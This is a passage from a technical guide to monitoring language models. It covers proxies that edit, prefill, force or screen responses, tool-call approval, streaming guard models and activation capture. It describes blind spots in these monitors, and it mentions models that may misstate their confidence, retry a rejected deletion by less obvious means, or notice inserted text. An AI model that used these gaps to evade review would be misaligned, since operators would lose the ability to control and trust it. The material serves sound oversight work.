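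Display tools also need to handle the log probability of −9999.0 that OpenAI may report for a token outside the 20 most likely. A program that took this value literally would calculate a probability of zero and a perplexity too large to store, and a single such token would distort the average for the whole answer. The value shows only that at least 20 other tokens were as likely or more likely, so the token's probability was at most 1/21, or about 4.8%.

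*every-other-token* can also scramble, replace or delete tokens as they arrive, and one of its stated aims is to see whether models correct themselves afterwards. The program can't test this within a single response, because it changes only the text the reader sees, not the context the model continues from.

### What the missing probabilities hide

A common measure of how undecided a model was about the next token is entropy:

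H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is in bits. It is 0 if one token has all the probability, and 1 if two tokens have 50% each. The sum covers the whole vocabulary, but a hosted model returns probabilities for at most a few tokens.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the interface returns the top five probabilities, which are 0.60, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02. These add up to 0.92 and contribute 1.44 bits. The other 0.08 is spread over 99,995 tokens in some unknown way, which leaves a range of possible values:

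- Entropy is lowest if the remaining probability is concentrated in as few tokens as possible. None of them can exceed 0.02, or it would have been in the top five. Four tokens at 0.02 each add 0.45 bits, for a total of 1.89.
- Entropy is highest if all 99,995 tokens are equally likely. They then add 0.08 × log₂(99,995 / 0.08) = 1.62 bits, for a total of 3.06.

The true entropy could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.1 bits, equivalent to choosing among 3.7 to 8.3 equally likely tokens. A tool that ignored the missing tokens would report 1.44 bits, and rescaling the five probabilities to sum to 1 would give almost the same number. Both results are below the lowest possible value, so the tool would make the model's token distribution look more concentrated than it was.

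In general, if the interface returns k of V tokens, the least likely of them has probability pₖ, and the omitted tokens have total probability R, then the gap between the two limits is about R × log₂((V − k) × pₖ / R). Returning more tokens reduces R and narrows the range. A display that showed the range, or at least R, would be less misleading than one that showed a single number.

### Why a likely token may not be true

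A token's probability measures how likely the model was to continue the text with that token, not whether the text is true. In the sample above, "Hello" had 73% and "Hi" had 27%, but neither greeting is true or false. A token's probability may be low only because there were several good ways to phrase the same fact, and it may be high because the model is repeating a popular misconception or an earlier mistake in the same answer.

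When the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, researchers can check whether the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. OpenAI did this in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), using part of a large multiple-choice exam. The average gap between GPT-4's probabilities and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before the training that turned it into an assistant, and 7.4 points afterwards. That result is for one old model, but it is a good reason not to assume that an assistant's probabilities match its accuracy.

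In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that a model's initial training tends to make it calibrated, but that later training and testing often reward a confident guess over admitting ignorance. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer looked definite, and it was clear that the model was guessing only because they repeated the question.

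When the interface returns no log probabilities, an operator can also send the same question 100 times and count the answers. If 60 agree, the standard error of that 60% is about 5 percentage points. This costs 100 times as much as asking once, and recent Claude models reject custom temperatures, so the operator can measure the variation only at Anthropic's default settings. Agreement doesn't prove the answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

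For models that reason before answering, running the same prompt several times can reveal more about their uncertainty than log probabilities. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to answer A in six runs out of ten and to answer B in the other four. By the time the model writes the letter, it is mostly copying the conclusion of its reasoning, so it might give that letter a probability of 99% in every run.

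Another approach is to ask the model how sure it is. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) compared models that reason at length with similar models that don't, and found that the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Asking works through any interface, since the stated confidence is ordinary text. But a model that had a reason to mislead its operator could misstate its confidence, so this method is better suited to catching honest mistakes than deception.

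### Why full logits would disclose more

The logits come from the model's last activation through a single matrix multiplication:

z = W h

The logits are Wh, where h is the final activation, a vector of d numbers, and W is a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. In a model with d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, all 100,000 logits are therefore linear functions of just 4,096 numbers. Anyone who knows W can recover h exactly from the logits if W's columns are linearly independent, as they normally are. A complete set of log probabilities reveals almost as much, because it equals the logits with the same number subtracted from each.

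Even without W, anyone who collected many full sets of logits would find that they all lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions, which reveals the size of the model's activations. A top-20 list contains far less information at each position, and the tokens it covers change from one position to the next.

Two 2024 papers showed that this was a practical problem for hosted models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues) recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, apart from an unavoidable ambiguity in the choice of coordinates for the activation space. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta) estimated that the activations of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 4,096 numbers. It also pointed out that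 customers could use the same property to notice when a provider had quietly replaced a model.

Full logits would therefore help outside monitors, but they would also help competitors copy the model. They would show only the end of the computation, so information that the model used in an early layer and discarded before the last one might leave no trace in them.

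## Changing, holding back or stopping a response

Besides recording traffic, a proxy can rewrite a request, alter a response, hold it back until a check is complete, or end it early. Editing part of a response can affect the rest only if the edit enters the model's context while the model is still generating.

| Intervention | Where it happens | Does the change enter the context of the current response? | What it requires |
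|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the request | Before the model starts | Yes | Any proxy |
| Editing text the provider has already sent | Between the provider and the application | No, though it may enter the next turn's context if the application sends the conversation back | Any proxy |
| Stopping and resubmitting with a prefill | Between two requests | Yes, as the beginning of the model's own response | A provider that accepts prefill |
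| Biasing token scores | At the provider, through a setting in the request | The bias does not, but the tokens it leads to do | An interface with that setting |
| Forcing tokens | Inside the serving engine | Yes | Control of the engine |

Steering, which changes activations instead of text, also requires control of the engine.

### Editing the request

Changes to the request are the easiest to make, and they affect the response from its first token. A proxy might add a rule to the system prompt, replace a customer's name with a placeholder, or remove a dangerous tool from the list of tools the model can call. Removing a tool is more reliable than adding a rule against using it. The model may not follow the rule, but a proxy can easily recognize and reject a call to a tool that isn't on the list.

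A proxy can also refuse to forward a request. Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can block prompts without running a proxy. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a feature, in beta since August 2026, that holds each prompt until the customer's own security server allows or denies it. The customer decides whether a server failure lets prompts through unchecked or blocks them all, which stops everyone's work. Anyone who builds a blocking check into a proxy faces the same choice.

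Newer Claude models can accept or reject an edit in the middle of a conversation depending on the customer's account. Anthropic checks for such edits on every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it checks only accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. A gateway developer could therefore successfully test an edit on an old account and still break a new customer's application. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes a setting that drops the affected reasoning instead of rejecting the request, but recommends it only as a stopgap. With this setting, the model continues without that reasoning, so a small edit to the system prompt could change its behavior in ways the operator didn't intend.

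### Editing text on its way out

*every-other-token* makes edits of this kind. It can reverse a token's letters, shuffle them, change their case, add a random symbol, delete the token, or swap it for a synonym from a table of 200. By default it reverses every other token. The edits never reach the model, although the documentation describes them as changing tokens "mid-generation". They therefore can't be used to test whether models correct themselves, which is one of the program's research questions.

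Suppose the model has generated "The capital of France is" and the reader's screen shows "ehT capital fo France si". The model's context still contains the original words, so it will probably continue with "Paris". To the reader, the model would falsely appear to have recovered from the scrambling.

The same problem affects another of the program's research questions, how much alteration it takes before "coherent reasoning" collapses. Raising the alteration rate makes the displayed text less readable but doesn't change the reasoning. The program's comparisons of providers and of system prompts are sounder, because they don't depend on the edits.

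To test self-correction, a researcher would have to put the altered text into the model's context. One way is to send it back in a new turn and ask the model to continue. The researcher would also need a control group of unaltered conversations, since models sometimes revise their answers without interference.

A proxy can still usefully edit outgoing text, for example to remove a private address, disable a link, or deliberately corrupt some output to test how the application handles it. But the edit may reach the model later. If a proxy replaces a phone number with "[removed]" and the application stores that version, the next request will present the edited reply as the model's own.

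### Restarting from an edited beginning

A prefill lets an outsider change a response partway through and have the model continue from the changed version. In an example from Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the user asks a multiple-choice question and the developer starts the reply with "The best answer is (". The model continues from the bracket, so it should write a letter next.

To use this on a response that is already streaming, a proxy would:

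1. hold back the latest text while it checks for a problem;
2. cancel the request if it finds one;
3. cut or rewrite the partial response;
4. send the original conversation again with the edited text as the beginning of the model's reply;
5. join the new text to whatever the application has already received.

The application receives one continuous answer, but the log should include both requests and the edit between them. If the application has already received some of the text and the proxy then edits that part, the user's copy will differ from the model's context.

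The leading American providers offer little support for prefilling responses. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept a prefill, and Anthropic's guide confirms that Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if given one. Among the older models, Anthropic planned to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, and plans to retire Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. Anthropic's list gives no retirement date for Haiku 4.5.

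Anthropic makes one exception for newer models. If a model's response ends in a refusal, Anthropic may return a token that lets a different model continue from the partial text. The developer has five minutes to use the token. The partial text has to match what the first model wrote, so a proxy can't use this exception to insert its own words.

Prefill is easier to find for open-weight models. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* accepts a prefill if the developer uses a special address and marks the last message as a prefix. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* also lets a developer supply the beginning of the model's reasoning. Huawei Cloud, which hosts DeepSeek models, documented the feature in August 2026. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* offers a common setting for DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. It does not list OpenAI or Google, and among Anthropic's models the setting can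 work only with the older ones.

Software that hides these differences can invalidate an experiment. Agno, a framework for building agents, automatically adds a user message when a conversation ends with a partial reply and the model doesn't accept prefill. This prevents an error, but the model then receives the partial reply as a finished turn and starts a new one. A researcher who looked only at the application's code would think the model had continued the partial reply. A proxy between the framework and the model would record the extra message.

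### Biasing and forcing tokens

Some interfaces let a developer raise or lower the scores of particular tokens through a setting called `logit_bias`. Trackr.Live explains that the engine adds the bias to the raw score before it applies the temperature or any other adjustment:

pᵢ = exp((zᵢ + bᵢ) / T) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + bⱼ) / T)

Here bᵢ is the bias for token i. In the earlier example, the three tokens "Paris", "a" and "Lyon" had logits of 5, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a bias of 3 on "Lyon" raises its probability from 1.6% to 24.5% and lowers that of "Paris" from 86.7% to 66.5%. A bias of −100 on "Paris" practically rules it out.

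Logit bias is a crude way to control a response. The bias applies wherever the token might occur, so a ban on "kill" also affects advice on how to kill a frozen program. The model may also spell the banned word with different tokens or use a synonym. Anthropic's list of request settings does not include `logit_bias`, and UK AISI's Inspect bridge drops it by default. An operator can instead make a response end at a particular phrase by supplying it as a stop string. Anthropic supports stop strings, but they also match only the exact text.

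Whoever controls the engine can force the next token. vLLM's *Logits Processor* includes an example that blocks every token except one. NVIDIA's *dynamo.logits_processing* includes a tool that forces a sequence of tokens and then ends the response. Each forced token joins the context as if the model had generated it. The log should mark forced tokens and keep the probabilities from before the intervention, because otherwise a forced token can appear to have had a probability of 100%.

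*Quote* is an engine built for this kind of experiment. It runs a researcher's code after processing the prompt, after each run of the model, after drawing a token, and after adding the token to the context. The code can force tokens, change the scores, or rewind the model to an earlier position.

Rewinding is necessary because the engine caches intermediate results that depend on earlier tokens. Suppose a model has written 60 tokens and a researcher wants to replace the fiftieth. The engine computed the cached results for tokens 51 to 60 with the old token in the context, so they would still depend on it if only the text were changed. The engine has to discard the cached results from position 50 onward, insert the new token, and generate the rest again.

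One of *Quote*'s examples comes from Avery Louis, a master's student at Stanford. Louis asked the model whether 2+2=4, told it to keep writing until it got the answer right, and had the engine replace each "4" with a "3". The model kept apologizing and trying again. Eventually it wrote wrong answers, such as 3.7, without any interference, and apologized for those too. In the other example, the prompt was "Tell me a cat fact" and the engine replaced "Cats" with "Lizards". The model then described lizards that climb onto cats' backs and remove parasites from their fur.

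Both examples show that forced tokens affect what the model writes next, which edits to outgoing text can't do. They don't establish that the model noticed the interference in the first case but not in the second. *Quote*'s developer asks whether the model was "playing along" with the lizards, and admits that the tools are too imprecise to determine this.

Both results have simpler explanations. "2+2=3" is visibly wrong, so a model might correct it no matter who wrote it, and the prompt had told the model to keep trying. By the time it wrote 3.7, its context was full of wrong sums followed by apologies, and language models tend to continue patterns. The cat fact is even harder to interpret, because the model could have written the same paragraph whether it treated the word "Lizards" as its own mistake, as an instruction, or as nothing unusual.

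These are also single runs that the developer chose because they were interesting. To find out whether the model detects forced tokens, a researcher would have to run each prompt many times and compare forced errors with errors the model made on its own and with the same errors in a user's message. If the model apologized equally often in all three cases, the apologies would be evidence that it recognizes bad arithmetic rather than tampering.

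### Whether models detect altered text

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues ran a controlled version of this experiment in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, in seven ways each. For each model, they kept the questions it answered consistently. They then inserted text arguing for one of the two options into the model's reasoning, the beginning of its answer, or an earlier turn.

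The researchers measured whether the model detected the inserted text, meaning that it said, when asked afterwards, that the text was not its own. They also measured whether it resisted the text, meaning that its final answer moved away from the option the text favored. When the inserted text argued against its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an unaltered response. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of the changes to its reasoning.

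Detection and resistance often occurred separately. When the researchers edited the beginning of an answer, Opus 4.5 flagged the edit but went along with it in 28% of cases, and returned to its usual preference without flagging anything in 12%. When they edited an earlier turn, it did the first in 4% of cases and the second in 28%. Differences in writing style mainly affected detection, while arguing for the "wrong" option mainly affected resistance. Resistance alone is weak evidence that a model has noticed an edit, because the model may just prefer the other option.

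Accidental clues can also inflate the results. Inspect's software added hidden formatting tags to some GPT-5.2 messages when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that the messages came from elsewhere, and removing them substantially changed how often models claimed the messages as their own. In another test, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which the earlier messages described misaligned actions. The team had no examples of Opus 4.5 misbehaving in this way, so it couldn't check how often the model would have disowned its own messages about such actions. Models can disown their own work, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with most of its successful coding transcripts.

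Most models didn't mention the edits unless asked. In a separate test of 14 models, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever commented on a replaced message when told simply to continue the conversation. An operator can't conclude that an edit went undetected just because the model didn't mention it.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of detection in the model's probabilities. They had five models continue their own answers and each other's. Every model's next-token entropy was lowest on its own text. The difference was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A prefill can make a model less certain about what to write next even if the model never mentions it.

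They also tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could report a prefill, meaning that somebody else had supplied the beginning of its answer. In one case they asked it to think of a food and began its answer with "Haggis is". When asked about the prefill, the model usually reported it. They then replaced the cached results for the user's question with those from a request to describe haggis. With replacements like this across five topics, the probability of reporting a prefill fell from between 56% and 99% to 16% for one topic and below 1% for the others. The model seems to compare its answer with a plan it formed while reading the question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of how models report on their own internal states, likewise found that models have some ability to distinguish earlier internal representations from text inputs.

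These findings limit what researchers can learn from edited transcripts. G. and Lindsey conclude that a model does not behave the same way after a prefill as it does naturally. If a safety test starts with inserted misbehavior and the model refuses to continue, the refusal might reflect good values or a suspicion that somebody else wrote the text. The same doubt applies when researchers edit and replay a transcript to find out what caused a particular action. Neither study covers the newest models, and outsiders can no longer run the prefill versions on current Claude models.

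### Rejecting a tool call

Interventions on agents often target the actions an agent is about to take rather than the text it has written. Inspect can apply an approval policy to every tool call in a model's response before the agent receives that response. In UK AISI's example, a person reviews shell commands and the software approves all other tool calls.

If the reviewer rejects a call, Inspect sends it back to the model with an explanation, the model generates again, and the agent receives only the new response. Suppose a model tries to free disk space by deleting a folder called `data`, and the reviewer rejects the command because the folder contains the only copy of some results. The model might then propose deleting `data/temp` instead. The agent receives only this safer command and continues as if the model had proposed it from the start.

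Deleting the call without telling the model would be simpler, but the agent might then treat the task as finished, or the model might make the same call in its next response. An explanation gives the model a reason to do something else. It also reveals that somebody is reviewing the model's actions, and a model trying to delete the folder could try again with a less obvious command. The agent assembles the conversation history but never received the rejection, so later requests would normally leave it out, and the model might repeat the call several turns later.

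A reviewer can also change a call's arguments. For tools that Inspect runs outside the sandbox, each approval permits one execution with exactly the approved arguments, so the agent can't get approval for one database search and then run another. Inspect can't enforce this for tools that run inside the sandbox.

UK AISI lists other limits. Approval doesn't cover what a command does after it starts, so approving a script means approving everything in it. It also doesn't cover searches or code that the model's provider runs. Some agents, including OpenAI's Codex with most current GPT models, have the model write a program that calls several tools. The reviewer sees the program as one call and can't separately review each tool it uses.

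### Screening a stream

For ordinary text, operators often use a guard model, a separate classifier that reads prompts and responses and flags harmful ones. It can check a response once it is complete, in chunks, or after every token.

The guard can judge a response more easily once it is complete. But if the check runs only at the end, the proxy must either hold back the entire response until then or let the user read it before the check.

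Checking every token lets a system stop a response as early as possible. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard from Alibaba's Qwen team that does this. The application sends the user's prompt to the main model and the guard at the same time. One part of the guard labels the prompt, and the surrounding software decides whether to continue. As the main model writes, a second part of the guard labels each new token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial.

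The disadvantage is that the guard has to judge a sentence before it is complete. "You can kill" might begin a threat or an explanation of how to close a frozen program. *FreoStream* (2026) defines the task as deciding, at each token, whether to continue or block, using only the user's prompt and the text so far. It identifies two common failures: blocking harmless text on sensitive subjects and missing attacks designed to get around a model's safety training.

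Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flagged one harmless token in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt 4.9% of harmless 500-token responses (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). Errors on neighboring tokens tend to occur together, which would lower this figure, but the token-level error rate is still a poor guide to how many users will have a response cut off.

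*SentGuard* (2026) checks each completed sentence, rather than every token or only the full response. A response of 500 tokens in 25 sentences therefore needs 25 checks instead of 500 or 1. The main model keeps writing while the guard checks, and the user receives only sentences that have passed. In tests on five safety benchmarks, *SentGuard* found unsafe content within fewer sentences than the guards it was compared with, including some that checked every token. A sentence is a sensible unit for prose but less so for code, where a harmful function may run for a hundred lines without a full stop.

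*Predict, Don't React* (2026) introduces StreamGuard, a guard that reads a partial response and estimates how harmful the likely continuations are. On a streaming benchmark, it stopped more unsafe responses on time and missed fewer than a comparable guard trained to find the point where a response becomes unsafe. StreamGuard needs only text, so a proxy can use it with a closed model. However, it may stop a response because it predicts harmful text that the model would not have written.

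### What a buffer costs

To keep harmful text from the user, a proxy has to hold back some tokens while the guard checks them. If it holds n tokens, the model writes r tokens per second, and each check takes c seconds, the added delay is:

delay = n / r + c

If a model writes 80 tokens per second, a 40-token buffer delays the first words by half a second, and a check that takes 0.1 seconds brings the delay to 0.6 seconds. The text then arrives at its usual speed. Holding an entire 800-token response would delay its first words by 10 seconds.

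This works only if the guard checks chunks as fast as the proxy collects them. At 80 tokens per second, the proxy collects a new 40-token chunk every half second. If the guard checks one chunk at a time and takes 0.7 seconds per chunk, it falls further behind with every chunk. It would finish checking the 800-token response 14.5 seconds after the model started writing, 4.5 seconds after the model had finished. The operator would need a faster guard, larger chunks, or several copies of the guard.

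A buffer also has to be long enough for the guard to recognize a problem, so slower detection requires a longer buffer. Suppose a harmful passage starts at token 200 and the guard flags it at token 260. With a 40-token buffer, the user has already received the text up to token 220, including the first 20 tokens of the passage.

Holding a tool call adds less delay than holding prose, because the application normally has to wait for the complete arguments anyway. The only added delay is the check itself. Even a slow check of each command may be acceptable for an agent that takes minutes to finish a task.

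When the proxy stops a stream, it has to do so in a way the application recognizes. If it just closes the connection, the application may treat this as a network error and send the same request again. A refusal message or a documented error is safer. The proxy should also cancel the request at the provider, which would otherwise keep generating unused text.

The provider may also stop a response. AWS, which sells access to Claude, tells customers to expect much more frequent refusals from Claude Fable 5 than from earlier Claude models. AWS doesn't charge for a refusal before the model starts writing, but it does charge for any tokens generated before a refusal partway through. The log should record whether the proxy or the provider ended the response. Otherwise, an operator might blame their own guard for the provider's refusals.

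### Why most alarms are false

A guard that performs well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms in use, because harmful requests are usually rare. Suppose an application receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A guard that detects 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
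|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are correct, or 0.9%. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

On a test set in which half the requests were harmful, 98.9% of the same guard's alarms would be correct. That share depends on how common harmful requests are, so operators need to estimate that rate for their own application before they can interpret a guard's test results.

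Raising the detection rate hardly increases the share of alarms that are correct. Even if a guard caught all 100 harmful requests, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at 90% detection, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless requests.

A solution that takes less compute is to check the flagged requests again. *PGuard* (2026) pairs a fast guard, which scores every token using the main model's activations, with a slower model that reasons about whatever the fast guard flags. Google DeepMind similarly combines a probe with a language model. A proxy without access to activations can use two text-based guards instead.

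Suppose the second guard in the example confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 2% of the false ones. That leaves 81 correct alarms and 200 false ones, so 29% of the remaining alarms are correct. If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, the workload falls from 841 hours to 23. The second guard reads only about 1% of the traffic, so it can be larger and slower than the first.

With the second guard, the system catches only 81 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 90. The calculation assumes that the second guard is equally good at recognizing all of the first guard's mistakes. If both mistake questions about medicine doses for questions about poisoning, the second will confirm many of the false alarms, and fewer than 29% of the remaining alarms will be correct.

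Operators should consider these numbers when deciding what an alarm triggers. If the first guard stopped responses by itself, it would block 9,999 harmless requests along with 90 harmful ones. Pausing the stream for a second check would only briefly delay most of the harmless ones. Suspending an account has more serious consequences for the user, so a person should review the conversation first.

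## Capturing activations from a model server

PGuard's fast guard scores tokens using the main model's activations, which no proxy outside the serving engine can obtain. The engine computes them in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) and soon overwrites them, so the operator of an open-weight model must add code that copies them in time.

vLLM has had a built-in way to do this since version 0.18. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that its main purpose is to help train draft models, small models that guess the next few tokens so that the main model only has to check them. Some draft models take the main model's activations as input, and vLLM already had code to pass these along. The new feature attaches a dummy draft model that saves its input instead of guessing tokens. The first version saved activations only for the prompt, but vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*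 now lists an option to include the generated tokens. The feature reads only the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, so an operator who wants something from inside a layer needs another tool.

### The steps of a capture

Suppose a company wants to run a probe on the activation at layer 16, at the last token of every prompt. Its tool has to:

1. Choose the layer and position. These must match the ones used to train the probe, down to the exact point within the layer. vLLM keeps the residual stream as two separate tensors (arrays of numbers), and *VERS* (2026) notes that the full residual stream is their sum. A tool that copied only one of them would store a vector of the right length with the wrong values.
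2. Copy the tensor to another part of the GPU's memory before the engine reuses the space. Large models are often split across several GPUs, each of which computes part of every layer. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes copying the residual stream just after the GPUs combine their results, so that nobody has to piece the parts together.
3. Match each row of the tensor to a request.
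4. Move the copy to the computer's main memory, preferably without making the GPU wait.
5. Store the vector, or reduce it to something smaller, such as the probe's score.

Matching rows to requests is difficult because a request's rows can change at every step. Suppose request A has a 120-token prompt, while B and C are each generating one token at a time. In the first step, A uses rows 0 to 119, B uses row 120 and C uses row 121. In the next step, A needs only one row, so B moves to row 1 and C to row 2. The tool therefore has to look up the engine's list of requests and starting rows at every step. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a system that does this inside vLLM. In 37,488 test runs of requests that shared batches, the system never attributed one request's data to another.

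Some of the engine's optimizations complicate the matching further. The engine may split a long prompt over several steps, so the tool has to join the pieces. vLLM's built-in extraction instead requires the operator to turn splitting off. The engine may also add empty rows to fill a batch to a standard size, and the tool has to discard these rows.

The third optimization, prefix caching, can leave gaps in the captured activations. If many requests start with the same 2,000-token system prompt, the engine computes it once and reuses the cached results. For a new request with 50 further tokens, it may compute activations only for those 50. The company's probe would still work, because vLLM always computes the last prompt token. A tool that needed activations for every token would have to turn off prefix caching or save the earlier activations. vLLM's built-in extraction saves them in the same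 kind of memory as the cached results.

### Why ordinary hooks slow the engine

Most open-weight models run on PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. PyTorch lets a developer attach a hook, a Python function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen component. A hook that copies the component's output takes only a few lines of code, so researchers often use hooks to study small models.

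Hooks conflict with the way fast engines run. Generating one token involves many short GPU programs, which the CPU normally launches one at a time. *CoRun* (2026) explains how engines avoid this with CUDA graphs, which record the whole sequence once and replay it with a single launch. The replay doesn't run Python code, so hooks never fire unless the operator turns CUDA graphs off. A simple hook also copies the tensor to main memory immediately, and the GPU waits until the copy is complete.

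Capturing activations through Python hooks can greatly slow a model server. *Language Model Security Modules* reports that vLLM kept 35% to 49% of its normal throughput when a probe ran through a Python hook, and at least 96.4% when the copying step was inside the CUDA graph. Blum and colleagues tested NNsight and TransformerLens, two popular research libraries that rely on Python code in this way. Changing the activations of a single layer increased the average time between tokens by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, compared with 1.2% with their own system.

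### How DMI-Lib avoids the delay

DMI-Lib, Yu and colleagues' tool, replaces the Python hook with a GPU operation that the CUDA graph can record. It also uses two ring buffers to separate copying an activation from moving it off the GPU. A ring buffer is a fixed block of memory. When the writer reaches the end, it returns to the start and reuses space that the reader has emptied.

1. Before each step, the main processor lists the requests and tokens that the engine is about to process.
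2. When the model reaches a capture point, the GPU copies the tensor into the first ring buffer, which is in its own memory.
3. The GPU adds a short note with the tensor's location and size to the second ring buffer, which the main processor can read quickly.
4. A background thread reads the notes and moves the tensors to main memory in batches, while the model continues.
5. The main processor matches the tensors to its list and divides them by request.

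Yu and colleagues found that DMI-Lib slowed offline work, in which the model processes a fixed set of requests as fast as it can, by 0.4% to 6.8%. They tested three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and used up to seven capture points in every layer. With seven points per layer, PyTorch hooks slowed the same work by 34% to 60%. In online serving, where requests arrive at random times, DMI-Lib caused an average slowdown of about 6% under moderate load. The offline tests used Hugging Face's Transformers library and the online tests used vLLM, so the online figure is more relevant to a production server.

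The ring buffers account for most of the improvement. Removing them raised DMI-Lib's slowdown from 1.4% to 21.6% while the model processed a prompt, and from 5.1% to 63.7% while it generated a token.

However, a ring buffer only helps with short bursts. It fills up if the model keeps producing activations faster than the connection to main memory can carry them. In one test with 325 capture points, including full attention patterns, DMI-Lib slowed the model by 575% to 726%. The operator can capture less, let the model wait, or let DMI-Lib skip some requests. Skipping requests reduced the slowdown in a similar test from 692% to 56%. An operator who does this should log which requests were skipped, since an investigator could otherwise mistake missing data for a fault.

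### When capture changes the output

Copying an activation can slightly change what the model computes. Yu and colleagues checked this by running Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, on vLLM with and without each capture point. Several capture points are inside the attention step, where the model computes a query, key and value for each token. The model compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to get attention scores, which determine how much of each earlier token's value it uses.

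| Capture point | Output at 16-bit precision (bf16) | Output at 32-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | Identical | Identical |
| Queries and keys | Changed | Identical |
| Values and attention outputs | Identical | Identical |
| Attention scores and patterns | Inaccessible | Inaccessible |
| Inputs and outputs of each layer's small neural network | Identical | Identical |
| Normalized final vector and logits | Identical | Identical |

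Capturing queries and keys is a problem at 16 bits because the engine normally merges several operations and keeps the intermediate results at higher precision. A capture point between those operations forces the engine to write the results to memory in 16 bits, and the extra rounding affects all later computations. Before relying on a capture tool, an operator should compare the model's outputs on the same prompts with the tool on and off, using the model and precision of the live service.

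Attention scores are inaccessible because fast engines never store them. These engines use FlashAttention, which computes the scores in small blocks and discards each block right after using it. Blum and colleagues modified FlashAttention to save only scores above a chosen threshold. Each token's scores add up to 100%, so at most 20 of them can reach 5%, however long the prompt is. In a test with 16,000-token prompts, saving scores this way increased the average time between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for computing the scores a second time. vLLM Hook instead saves the queries and keys, then recalculates the scores for the attention heads the operator selected.

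### Choosing a capture tool

Ko and colleagues' sample vLLM Hook configuration file for detecting prompt injections (instructions hidden in the text a model reads) lists 41 attention heads and requests data only for the last token. According to IBM's *vLLM.hook*, capturing just the last token takes about the same time however long the prompt is. The plug-in includes code to capture layer outputs, queries and keys, and developers can add their own.

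Yu and colleagues found that with an older version of vLLM Hook, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token as without it, even at one request per second. That version paused the model to copy data to main memory and prevented vLLM from using CUDA graphs. Version 1, from November 2026, captures data inside the graphs by default. Ko and colleagues describe its effect on generation speed as small, so the old result is no longer a good reason to avoid the plug-in.

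*vLLM-Lens* captures only the residual stream unless someone edits its source code, but it works with models spread over many GPUs and several machines, and each request in a batch can have its own capture settings. Its developers have used it to run three lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model. In their speed test on a 30-billion-parameter model, capturing one layer was 8.1 times as fast as with Transformers and about 20% slower than running vLLM with no capture.

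interp-engine comes from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, describes 34 capture points with the same names in every supported model, which makes it easier to compare models. The engine is built on vLLM and completed one analysis of DeepSeek-V4-Flash about seven times as fast as Transformers. Lin also reports more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers for large models. Neuronpedia compared the engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models, and found errors in some of the other tools.

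| Tool | What it captures | Models and scale | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's built-in extraction | Layer outputs | One machine with one or more GPUs | 42% slower when reading prompts in batches of 32, according to DMI-Lib's developers |
| DMI-Lib | Most points inside and between layers | Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 models | About 6% slower in moderate online serving, according to its developers |
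| vLLM Hook, version 1 | Layer outputs, queries and keys | Needs a configuration file for each model and task | "Small" slowdown, according to its developers |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Up to a trillion parameters on several machines | About 20% slower than vLLM alone, according to its developers |
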